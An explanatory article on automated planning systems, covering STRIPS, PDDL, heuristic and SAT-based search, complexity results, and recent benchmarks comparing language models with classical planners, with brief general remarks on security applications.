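# Automated planning systems: what they can and cannot do, and what this means for security

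## What a planning system is

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. A planning system takes a description of the current situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and returns a course of action. Researchers have built such systems to steer a laboratory robot between rooms, sequence the work of the Voyager spacecraft, schedule factory jobs and direct squads of enemy soldiers in a video game. The same vocabulary describes all of these systems, and a very small example can introduce it.

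### One truck, two depots, one package

A truck and a package are both at depot A. The package has to get to depot B.

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. Here it records whether the truck is at A or B, and whether the package is at A, at B or in the truck, so there are six (2 × 3) possible states. The description leaves out other facts, such as the weather and the colour of the package.

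An *action* turns one state into another. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. Loading requires the truck and the package to be at the same depot and puts the package in the truck. Unloading requires the package to be in the truck and leaves it at the truck's current depot. Driving moves the truck and anything inside it to the other depot.

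| State | Truck | Package | Possible actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | at B | at A | drive (to state 2) |
| 2 (start) | at A | at A | drive (to 1), load (to 3) |
| 3 | at A | in truck | unload (to 2), drive (to 4) |
| 4 | at B | in truck | drive (to 3), unload (to 5) |
| 5 (goal) | at B | at B | load (to 4), drive (to 6) |
| 6 (goal) | at A | at B | drive (to 5) |

The *goal* is the condition "the package is at B". It does not mention the truck, so states 5 and 6 both satisfy it. The starting state, the actions and the goal make up a *planning task*. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. The obvious plan here is load, drive, unload, which passes through states 2, 3, 4 and 5.

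The mathematical version mainly adds notation. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, uses γ(s, a) for the state that results from performing action a in state s. So γ(2, load) = 3, γ(3, drive) = 4 and γ(4, unload) = 5, but γ(1, load) has no value because the truck and the package are at different depots in state 1. A sequence of actions solves the task if γ has a value at every step and the last value is a goal state.

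Nobody writes out such a table for a realistic task. Planners work instead from general descriptions of actions, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Loading looks roughly like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters   (?p - package ?d - depot)
  :precondition (and (truck-at ?d) (package-at ?p ?d))
  :effect       (and (in-truck ?p) (not (package-at ?p ?d))))
```

The top line names the action. The parameters line declares two blanks, marked by question marks, which the planner fills with a specific package and depot. This lets one definition cover loading at A, loading at B and loading any other package added later. The precondition line requires the truck and the package to be at the same depot. The effect line adds the fact that the package is in the truck and uses "not" to remove the fact that the package is at the depot.

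The effect line leaves out the truck's position. Under the language's rules, which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) set out in *PDDL*, any fact that an action's effects do not mention stays the same. Patrik Haslum's guide, *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, explains that for the starting state, the user lists only the facts that are true, and every unlisted fact counts as false.

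### Any plan, or the best plan

Load, drive, unload is one of several plans that would deliver the package. The truck could also drive to B and back empty first, which makes a five-step plan. *Satisficing* planning accepts any valid plan, while *optimal* planning requires one with the least cost. Each action is assigned a cost, such as fuel, money or time, and the cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs. If every action costs 1, the detour plan costs 5 and the direct plan costs 3. An optimal planner must also prove that no plan costs less than 3, which is usually harder than finding the direct plan.

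The International Planning Competition, a recurring contest between planning programs, has run separate contests for optimal and satisficing planners since 2004. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring. An optimal planner earns one point for a task it solves at least cost and nothing otherwise. A satisficing planner earns the cost of a good reference plan divided by the cost of its own, so the five-step delivery would score 3/5, or 0.6, against a three-step reference plan. A third contest, for "agile" planners, ignores plan quality and rewards speed, with full marks for an answer within a second, falling to zero at five minutes. Optimal plans can be much harder to find than other valid plans. In one set of 2023 tasks, which involved fitting quantum algorithms onto real quantum hardware, the organisers found that planners could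 find a solution fairly easily, but optimal solutions remained difficult.

### From STRIPS to the planning competition

The practice of describing an action by the facts it requires, adds and deletes goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) designed the program for Shakey, a robot that had to find its way between rooms and push boxes.

When a robot moves, most things do not change, and a logical description of the world has to express this somehow. This difficulty is called the *frame problem*. Nilsson and Fikes's colleague Cordell Green had built an earlier system that treated planning as the proof of a single theorem. A draft of *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) explained that this approach needed special axioms for everything an action left alone, and that after each move the program might have to prove again that a box was still where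 it had been. STRIPS avoided the problem by adopting the convention that an action changes only the facts on its two lists. It kept logical proof for narrower questions, such as whether an action's preconditions held, and searched for a plan by working on differences between the current state and the goal. In the truck example, the missing fact is "package at B". Unloading at B would supply it, so the planner next tries to achieve the preconditions of unloading.

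Two decades later, in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called the program extremely limited. It assumed that only one action happens at a time, that actions take no time, and that nothing changes except through the plan. They also considered their answer to the frame problem vague and flawed. Most planning research nevertheless built on the STRIPS framework for many years, and they suggested that its severe simplifications may have made early progress possible.

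A committee led by Drew McDermott of Yale University created PDDL in 1998 as a common notation for the first planning competition. The committee restricted the language to what it called the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions exist and what they do. It left out advice on when to try each action, so that any planner could be given the same task. Five planners took part in the opening round, according to the results page of the International Planning Competition. In 2023 the classical track had 65 entries from 23 teams, and four other tracks covered numerical quantities, hierarchies of tasks, learning and chance. The organisers scheduled new numeric contests for May and June 2026.

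Planners now solve many more tasks than they did in 1998. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) ran 29 planners from past competitions on modern computers, using tasks from 42 domains. The best of the 1998 planners solved 42 tasks. Fast Forward, from 2000, solved 537; LAMA, from 2008, solved 644; and Levitron, from 2023, solved 953. Average performance has improved steadily since 2008, but newer planners are not better in every domain. In one domain from 2008, a planner from 2000 solves all 30 tasks, while almost none of the others solves more than 20.

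### Three families

All the competition programs are *classical planners* or extensions of them. They take a formal description of the task, which a person usually has to write, and return either a complete plan or a report that none exists, unless they run out of time or memory first. If the description is right and the program has no bugs, the plan will work.

Game-playing programs take in the rules of a game and the current position and return a single move. A full plan would be of little use to them because an opponent chooses every second action. If a rival could move the package after each step the truck takes, the plan "load, drive, unload" would be unreliable. Nau notes that chess programs search a limited distance ahead, make one move, and search again after the opponent replies.

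Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text, can take a request in ordinary words. They may produce a list of steps, or a PDDL description for a classical planner to work on. With access to tools such as a web browser or a command line, they can also carry out the actions one by one. Nobody has to specify preconditions and effects, because the model draws on what it learned in training. This makes it far easier to apply to a messy task than a classical planner, but the method itself doesn't guarantee that each step will be possible after the previous one.

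### Uncertain effects and replanning

In the truck example, every action has exactly the effects in its description. Suppose instead that loading fails one time in ten and leaves the package on the dock. The fixed sequence then delivers the package nine times in ten. A better solution is a *policy*, which assigns an action to each state: load if the package is on the dock at A, and drive if it is in the truck at A. This policy repeats loading until it succeeds, which takes 1/0.9, or about 1.1, attempts on average. Classical planners don't model chance. The planning competition tests planning with probabilities in a separate track, which has its own language.

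Another remedy is *replanning*, which means checking the actual situation during execution and making a new plan when the old one no longer fits. *Planning in advance*, by contrast, means producing the whole plan before carrying it out. Nau describes an eager and a lazy way of replanning. The eager system makes a plan, performs only the first action, checks the result and plans again. It reacts quickly to surprises, but it may pause repeatedly to compute while the situation changes. The lazy system follows its plan until a check predicts failure, which saves computation but may miss a better plan that has become possible in the meantime.

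Shakey needed a way to monitor its plans from the start, because the state after an action often differed from the one the planner had expected. Fikes and Nilsson solved this by working out, for each point in the plan, only the facts that the remaining steps depended on. In the truck example, unloading needs state 4, driving needs state 3 and loading needs state 2. After each action, the monitoring program checks these conditions from the end of the plan backwards. If the package is already at B, the system stops. If the package has fallen out at A, the system repeats the loading. It has to plan again only in state 1, with the truck at B and the package back at A, because that state matches no point in the plan.

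### What limits a planner, and why security planners care

Planning systems fall short for four main reasons. First, search can require too much computation. With ten depots and ten packages, the six states become about 260 billion. Second, the planner itself can make mistakes, as when a language model proposes to unload a package that nobody has loaded. Third, the planner may lack information or face opponents. The dispatcher may not know which depot holds the package, and a thief may be making plans of his own. Fourth, the *world model*, the planner's representation of how actions change the world, may be wrong or incomplete. If the bridge between the depots is closed and the model omits this, even a flawless search on a faster computer will return a useless plan.

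Military interest in automated planning dates back to STRIPS, which the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency and NASA sponsored. Much security work has the form of a planning task. An intruder in a computer network controls some machines, has techniques that work only under certain conditions, and wants to reach a particular server. A military staff compares several ways of carrying out a mission. A government in a nuclear crisis chooses its moves against another government that is doing the same. A lone attacker may have the intent and the materials but not know which steps to take in which order. Working out such sequences takes skilled people, who are scarce. A program that did it cheaply would let more attackers and defenders attempt more, to the extent that its plans worked in the real world. The PDDL manual contains a military example, a plan to move friendly forces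 out of an area and then shell it, with the precondition that no friendly unit remains there. A planner can check that precondition only against its own list of units, and under the convention that unlisted facts are false, it treats an unreported unit as absent.

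## How planners search and why the cost explodes

The most direct way to find a plan is to try every possible action from the starting state, then every possible action from each resulting state, and so on until the program reaches a goal state. In the truck example this takes very little computation. From the start (state 2), one action leads to state 1 or state 3, a second leads to state 4, and a third leads to state 5, where the package is at B. The program examines every state one action away before any state two actions away, so the first plan it finds is a shortest one. Researchers call this *blind search* because the program has no information about which states are closer to the goal.

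### Counting states and steps

With k depots and n packages, the truck has k possible positions, and each package has k + 1, because it can be at any depot or in the truck. The number of states is therefore k(k + 1)^n. Ten depots and ten packages give 10 × 11^10, or about 2.6 × 10^11 states. A computer that examined a million states per second would need three days to check them all. Ten more packages would add only a few lines to the PDDL file but would raise the number of states to 6.7 × 10^21, and the same computer would need about 210 million years.

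Helmert and Keller (2019) note in their lecture slides, *Computational Complexity of Planning*, that a standard shortest-path method solves a planning task in time polynomial in the number of states, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that number, such as its square or cube. The cost explodes because the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the task's description.

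The same growth limits how deep a blind search can go. If b actions are possible at every step, there are b^d action sequences of length d, so a search that can examine N sequences reaches a depth of log_b(N). Examining ten times as many sequences adds log_b(10) steps, whatever the depth was before, because log_b(10N) = log_b(N) + log_b(10). That is 3.3 more steps with two choices per step, one with ten choices, and half a step with a hundred. In the task with ten depots, the truck can always drive to nine other places and can load or unload up to ten packages, so b lies between 9 and 19. At 19, ten times the computation adds 0.8 of a step.

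This arithmetic counts every sequence separately, although many sequences end in the same state. A truck can load ten packages in 3,628,800 different orders, but only 1,024 different sets of packages can be on board at any point along the way. A program that stores each state it reaches, and ignores that state when it turns up again, avoids most of the repetition. Storing the states takes memory, and each new package still multiplies the number of states by eleven.

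### Estimating the distance to the goal

Practical planners avoid exploring most states by using a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. *Greedy best-first search* keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest estimate next. The planner has to derive the estimate from the PDDL description alone.

A very successful way to do this is to ignore the harmful effects of actions. In the truck example, the planner strikes out every effect marked "not". After a truck drives from A to B, it is at both depots, and a loaded package is both in the truck and on the dock. Facts only accumulate, so no action can remove a fact that another action needs. A plan for this simplified task is called a *relaxed plan*, and the planner uses its length as the estimate.

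| State | Relaxed plan | Estimate | True distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: truck at B, package at A | drive to A, load, unload at B | 3 | 4 |
| 2: both at A (start) | load, drive, unload | 3 | 3 |
| 3: truck at A, package in truck | drive, unload | 2 | 2 |
| 4: truck at B, package in truck | unload | 1 | 1 |

In state 1 the estimate is one too low, because the relaxed truck still counts as being at B after it drives away and does not have to drive back. The estimates still guide the search correctly. From the start it can go to state 1, with an estimate of 3, or to state 3, with an estimate of 2. It picks state 3, then state 4, and reaches the goal without exploring the empty trip to B.

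*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) explains how the planner Fast Forward (FF) finds relaxed plans. FF first lists the facts that are true now, then repeatedly adds every fact that one round of actions could produce, until all the goals appear. In the truck example, the first round adds "package in truck" and "truck at B", and the second adds "package at B". FF then works backwards, choosing an action to produce each required fact. It chooses unload for the goal, then load and drive for the preconditions of unloading. Because relaxed actions never delete facts, no choice conflicts with another and FF never has to backtrack. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that the whole computation takes polynomial time.

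An earlier planner, HSP, used the same simplification but counted the actions needed for each goal separately and added the counts. Suppose two packages are in the truck at A and both must go to B. Each needs a drive and an unloading, so HSP's method gives 2 + 2 = 4. FF extracts a relaxed plan in which the two deliveries share the drive, and gets the correct answer, 3.

The simplification can hide a dead end. Suppose the truck has fuel for two trips and first drives to B empty. It then has fuel for one more trip but needs two, so delivery is impossible. The estimate is still 3, because the relaxed plan never uses up fuel and still counts the truck as being at B after it leaves. FF's main search method never goes back on an improvement it has found. When it gets stuck in such a dead end, FF starts over with a slower search that considers every state.

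### A* and the proof that a plan is cheapest

Greedy search uses only the estimated distance to the goal, so it may return a high-cost plan. The algorithm *A\** (pronounced "A star") also counts the cost so far. For each state it computes f = g + h, where g is the lowest known cost of reaching that state and h is the heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. It always explores the state with the lowest f next.

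In the truck example, the start has f = 0 + 3 = 3. Loading gives f = 1 + 2 = 3, and driving empty to B gives f = 1 + 3 = 4. A* follows the loaded truck through states 3 and 4, each with f = 3, and then takes the goal state from its list with f = 3 + 0 = 3. Apart from states already reached by a shorter path, the list then contains only state 1, with f = 4. Any other plan would have to pass through state 1 and take at least four steps, so the three-step plan is optimal.

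That last step works only if the heuristic never overestimates, a property called *admissibility*. Any plan that A* has not yet found must pass through some state still on its list. If h is never too high, f at that state is no more than the cost of the cheapest plan through it. When A* selects a goal state with cost C, every other entry has an f of at least C, so no cheaper plan can remain. If h can be too high, a state on the cheapest path may have an inflated f and stay on the list while A* returns a plan that costs more.

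The length of the shortest relaxed plan is an admissible estimate, since every real plan is also a relaxed plan. But finding the shortest relaxed plan is hard, so practical estimates are often inadmissible (Betz and Helmert, 2009). FF's quick method, for example, may return a relaxed plan longer than necessary. Optimal planners therefore need other heuristics. They also have to explore more, because A* must examine every state it can reach with an f below C to prove that a plan is optimal. A satisficing planner can stop at the first goal state it finds.

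### LAMA

LAMA, the standard satisficing planner, combines these methods. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes how it adds a second source of guidance, called *landmarks*. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for the task. In the truck example, "package in truck" and "truck at B" are landmarks, because no plan can deliver the package without them. LAMA finds landmarks before it starts searching, then favours states reached by paths on which many of them have already come true. With ten packages, there are ten landmarks of the form "package in truck" alone, so the search can make progress one package at a time even when the goal is many steps away.

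Counting landmarks alone can mislead the search. After loading the package, the truck still has to reach B and deliver it. After driving to B empty, the truck still has to load the package and deliver it. Both cases leave two landmarks, although only the first move helps. The relaxed plan distinguishes them, with an estimate of 2 after loading and 3 after driving empty. LAMA keeps a separate list of states for each heuristic and alternates between the lists, so that when one estimate is uninformative, the other can still guide the search. It also keeps priority lists of states reached by actions that either heuristic identifies as useful. Whenever the search finds a state with a better estimate than any before it, it takes the next 1,000 states from these priority lists.

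LAMA first runs a greedy search to find a plan quickly. It then looks for lower-cost plans with *weighted A\**, which ranks states by f = g + w × h. The larger the weight w, the more the search favours states that seem close to the goal over states reached at low cost. Each time LAMA finds a better plan, it lowers the weight and restarts the search, until time runs out or there is nothing left to search. If time runs out first, the user has a valid plan but no proof that it is the lowest-cost one.

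LAMA won the satisficing contest at the 2008 planning competition by a margin that surprised its developers. When Richter and Westphal switched its features on and off to see which had helped, repeated search improved plan quality throughout. On the competition tasks, however, the relaxed-plan heuristic did significantly worse when it used action costs than when it simply counted actions. Every other cost-sensitive planner in the contest lost to FF, which ignored costs. In one domain nearly all actions cost nothing, so an estimate of pure cost could be zero in many states and give the search no direction. Landmarks made up for much of the harm that using costs did to LAMA's performance.

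### Planning as a logic puzzle

The main alternative to searching through states is *planning as satisfiability*, which Henry Kautz and Bart Selman introduced in 1992 and which became known through their program Satplan. This method turns the question "is there a plan of T steps?" into a formula of true-or-false variables and passes it to a *SAT solver*, a general program that looks for values that make a formula true.

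In the truck example, one variable stands for "the package is at A at time 0", another for "the truck drives at step 1", and so on for every fact and action at each time. Some parts of the formula state the start and the goal. Others require that if the truck loads the package at step 1, both are at A at time 0 and the package is in the truck at time 1. The formula must also rule out changes without a cause, so if the package is at A at time 0 and not at time 1, the truck must have loaded it at step 1. This is the frame problem again. STRIPS avoided it by convention, but Satplan has to write out these rules for every step.

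Satplan tries T = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the solver finds a solution. For the truck, the solver finds none with one or two steps. With three, it returns values that the program translates into the plan load, drive, unload. If each step allows only one action, the first plan found is a shortest one. When no plan exists, the loop needs an upper limit on T to stop.

The approach can use less memory. *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling*, a conference tutorial by Rintanen (2016), shows that A* and greedy search can need exponential memory even when the plan is short, while a basic SAT solver needs only a polynomial amount. All of them can take exponential time. In 1999 Kautz and Selman predicted that SAT solvers would improve so much faster than planners that research on planning methods would become superfluous. But by the time of Richter and Westphal's paper, heuristic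 search was the dominant approach to satisficing planning.

### What complexity theory has proved

Planners have improved greatly since 1998. Complexity theory addresses whether some future method could make all planning tasks easy. It sorts problems into classes by how the time or memory they require grows with input size.

*P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. *NP* contains those where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take much longer. *PSPACE* contains those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a program could try all the candidate solutions one at a time, reusing the same memory. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method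 for all of them. It is *PSPACE-complete* if it is in PSPACE and at least as hard as everything else there.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. "Propositional" means that specific objects already fill all the blanks in the actions.

The first half shows that polynomial memory is enough. With n facts there are at most 2^n states. If a plan exists, the shortest one never visits a state twice, because the loop could be cut out, so it has fewer than 2^n steps. A plan that long can take too much memory to write down. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs has 1,048,575 moves. Instead, the program checks whether there is a halfway state that it can reach from the start in half the steps and from which it can reach the goal in the other half.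 It splits each half in the same way, and reuses the memory of the first half for the second. The task with ten depots and ten packages has 120 facts, so the splitting goes about 120 levels deep and the program has to store only about that many halfway states at once. This would take far too long to be practical, but the theorem only concerns memory.

The second half shows that planning is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. Bylander described an idealised computer, a Turing machine, as a planning task. The facts record which symbol is in each memory cell and what the machine is doing. Each step of the machine becomes three actions, and the goal is for the machine to output yes. A planner that was fast on every STRIPS task could therefore quickly solve any problem that needs only polynomial memory.

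Simplifying the actions does not help much. The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects, a limit that all three actions in the truck example meet. Planning becomes solvable in polynomial time if preconditions require only that facts be true and no action ever deletes a fact, which is the simplification behind FF's heuristic. Bylander showed that even then, finding the shortest plan remains NP-hard. He left the exact complexity class of a few restricted versions open, and Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues were still working on such cases three decades later in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS* (2026).

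*Blocksworld*, a standard test domain, shows that finding a plan can be much easier than finding the best one. Blocks stand in stacks on a table, and the planner must rearrange them one block at a time. Rintanen's tutorial gives 13 possible states for three blocks and 4,596,553 for nine. Even so, a planner can solve any of these problems without searching, by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. This moves no block more than twice. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1991) proves that finding a plan with the fewest moves is NP-hard, even when the goal specifies the position of every block.

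The difficulty comes from what they call *deadlocks*. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can go to its final place until the other has moved, so one of them must first be put on the table. When many deadlocks overlap, the planner must choose which blocks to put aside so that as few as possible move twice. *On the Complexity of Blocks-World Planning*, a report by the same two researchers, adds that a simple hill-climbing method finds the best plan when there are no deadlocks.

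### When the planner cannot see everything

All these results assume that the planner knows the exact state. In *planning under partial observation*, it has only incomplete or noisy information, like a dispatcher who does not know which depot holds the package. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies tasks in which actions have chance effects, a table lists every state, and the goal is to maximize expected reward. If the planner always sees the state, the problem is in P. If it sees only part of the state and the number of steps is fixed in advance (a *finite horizon*), the problem is PSPACE-complete.

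The difficulty comes from having to prepare for every possible series of observations, not from the number of states, since the input already lists every state. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million series after 20 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with unlimited computation beforehand, there is probably no way to carry out the best policy using only polynomial time and memory during execution.

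Without a limit on the number of steps (an *infinite horizon*), the problem becomes *undecidable*, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves this for the question of whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. This is because a longer plan may always be slightly better. If loading fails one time in ten and the truck has no sensor, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, two with 0.99 and three with 0.999. This case is easy to calculate, but in general the planner cannot compute a length beyond which it can stop looking.

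The problem is undecidable only if the answer must be exact or distant rewards count in full. Madani and colleagues' result for approximate answers covers only tasks in which later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If each step's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, all the rewards after step 100 make up less than 0.003 per cent of the largest possible total. A planner can ignore those rewards and still come very close to the best value, though the computation may be enormous.

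A planner that accepts only plans that are certain to succeed also avoids undecidability, because the exact probabilities no longer matter. It only has to track the set of states it might be in, but the number of possible sets grows very quickly. Five facts allow 32 states and more than four billion sets of states. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, proved that when facts and actions describe the task, as in PDDL, this problem is complete for 2-EXP, a class whose time limits grow like 2 to the power of 2^n. With uncertain effects but full observation, it is complete for EXP, where the limits grow like 2^n.

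### From worst cases to practical limits

These theorems describe the hardest tasks that can be written in a given language, but the same language can also contain very easy tasks, so useful planning is still possible. The truck actions fall within Bylander's PSPACE-complete restriction, yet a truck with enough fuel can fetch the packages one at a time, with at most four actions each. This gives a plan of at most 40 steps, without any search, for the task with 2.6 × 10^11 states. But finding the shortest route is NP-hard if the roads have different lengths, because the task then contains the travelling salesman problem. Helmert (2001) analysed a family of such transport tasks to identify the features that make them hard. *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* reports the same division in many competition domains, where deciding whether any plan exists takes polynomial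 time, while deciding whether one exists within a given length is NP-complete.

Rintanen's tutorial gives reasons why real planning is often feasible. Practical plans are usually short enough to write down and check, which puts the problem in NP, where good heuristics and solvers work well. When resources are plentiful, finding some plan is often trivial. Bylander did not analyze heuristic methods, and he suggested that average difficulty might be a better guide than the worst case.

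But success in competitions is weaker evidence about real tasks than it looks. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that almost none of the benchmarks of their time were particularly hard. They designed FF by experimenting on some of those benchmarks, and acknowledged that this biased the system towards the ones they used. A planner that does well on such tasks can exploit their structure, but a new task may have a different structure or very little.

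The theorems rule out a general method that is fast on every task. For classical planning, this conclusion rests on the standard assumption that P and PSPACE are different. For planning with uncertain effects, it needs no assumption, because mathematicians have proved that some problems in EXP have no polynomial-time solution. Bylander stressed that his results hold for every kind of planner, so they also apply to a program that learned to plan from examples. Rintanen's tutorial points out that choosing only the next action and postponing the rest doesn't help, because knowing that an action is a safe first step amounts to knowing that a complete plan exists. A better planner can still solve far more of the tasks people care about by finding structure that earlier programs missed.

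## Language models that write plans

A large language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it writes a plan the same way, as a list of actions. Nothing in the program tracks unexplored states or checks whether an action's preconditions hold, unless the model does so in its own text. From 2022 to 2024, a group at Arizona State University argued that language models could not plan on their own, and the group's tests supported that view. By 2026, the best models solved about as many competition-style tasks as the best classical planners.

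### The case that models cannot plan

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2022) tests whether language models can reason about actions and their effects. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) lists the scores of ten language models on one part of PlanBench, a set of 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. Classical planners solve these tasks easily. The best of the ten, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent, and GPT-4 solved about 35 per cent.

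The researchers also disguised the tasks. In Mystery Blocksworld, every action and relation has a different name, but the preconditions and effects are the same. In the truck example, "load" might become "vonk" and "package-at" might become "q7x". A classical planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so the change does not affect it. No model solved as many as 5 per cent of the disguised tasks, and most solved none unless the prompt contained a worked example. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back, GPT-4 solved 10 per cent.

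Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, attributed these failures to *approximate retrieval*, in which a model recalls text about similar problems and adapts it without working out what each action does. That would explain why unfamiliar names reduce performance so much. The researchers also argued that a model cannot be carrying out a search whose length depends on the problem, because it does the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is.

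They thought other researchers had mistaken knowledge about planning for the ability to plan. A model can write a sensible-looking wedding plan because the usual steps appear in many texts. But a plan can only be carried out if no step spoils another, and people rarely check a wedding plan for that. When the group reduced the interference between actions in its test tasks, the models guessed workable plans more often.

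The group tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which means colouring connected points so that no two neighbours match. Asking the model to check its own work lowered its score, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring that it had already found. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that success after extra training on planning examples is not evidence of planning, because such training only converts the task into retrieval from memory.

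Their proposal, *LLM-Modulo*, has the model only suggest plans, while separate programs check each plan by simulating it against a formal description of the task. If an action is impossible or the goal remains unmet, the checkers report the fault and the model tries again. The system returns only plans that pass, so it may return nothing if the model never suggests a valid one. Someone also still has to supply the task description. Valmeekam's group reported that this loop solved 82 per cent of a sample of the Blocksworld tasks.

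### The first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a *reasoning model*, trained to work through a problem in written steps before answering. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones, and 37.3 per cent when the names were completely random strings. The argument from computation was now much weaker, because a model that can write more steps for a harder problem no longer does the same amount of computation for every answer.

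But Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview solved only 23.6 per cent of 110 larger tasks, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. They also made 100 of the small tasks impossible by adding a goal that contradicted the others. The model identified 27 as impossible but wrote a full plan for 54. They pointed out that recognising impossible tasks matters in network security, where an analyst may want to establish that no sequence of attacks can reach a given system. o1-preview cost $42 per hundred tasks and took about 40 seconds on each ordinary one. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every task in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

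### Models against competition winners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2026). They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. The validation program VAL then checked every plan.

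The researchers compared the models with LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each classical planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu was the strongest of the three.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, disguised names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld (restack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
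| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (paint a floor pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collect samples and images) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (push boxes to targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
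| Total (of 360) | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks, 245, and GPT-5 matched LAMA, which solved 204. GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Some valid plans had several hundred steps, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729.

Gemini leads by only 11 tasks in 360, with a single attempt at each, and the three classical planners solve at least 253 between them. Results also differ widely between domains. The models did best where a plan repeats the same short pattern, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Rovers, LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer than half as many. In Miconic, all three classical planners solved every task and Gemini missed nine. A lift can always carry its passengers one at a time, so these failures probably come from mistakes in very long plans. Sokoban is hard for a different reason. The player can push a box but not pull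 it, so one push into a corner can make the task impossible many moves before anything looks wrong.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it solved many of the Blocksworld tasks by first putting every block on the table, a method that requires no search. A classical planner has no such domain-specific method and must work out a plan from the PDDL description alone. Some of Gemini's strength therefore comes from knowing the domain. That knowledge still benefits the user, but Gemini may lack it for a task that nobody has written about.

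The classical planners needed far less computing power, typically taking seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. A classical planner is usually the sensible first choice when a correct PDDL description already exists. Language models are most attractive when no such description exists, but they received one in this test, so the results do not show how well they plan from a messy request.

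### What disguised names still reveal

Corrêa and colleagues ran all 360 tasks again with random strings in place of every name. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks, down from 245, GPT-5 solved 152, down from 205, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 93, down from 157. GPT-4.1 solved none, down from 20. Meaningful names still help every model, but they now make only a small difference for the best one. Gemini's reasoning was longer on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

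Gemini regularly recognised four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure, for example by noticing that the rules described pushing things around a grid. It never identified the other four. The disguise lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition were the main reason for its success, Gemini should have done much worse in the domains it failed to recognise. Retrieval is therefore a poor explanation of these results, although it fitted the models of 2022 to 2024 well.

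Older models still show the effect clearly. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless tokens. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B fell from 67.5 per cent with ordinary names to 40 per cent with only meaningless tokens. The model wrote more malformed or impossible actions and never declined to answer.

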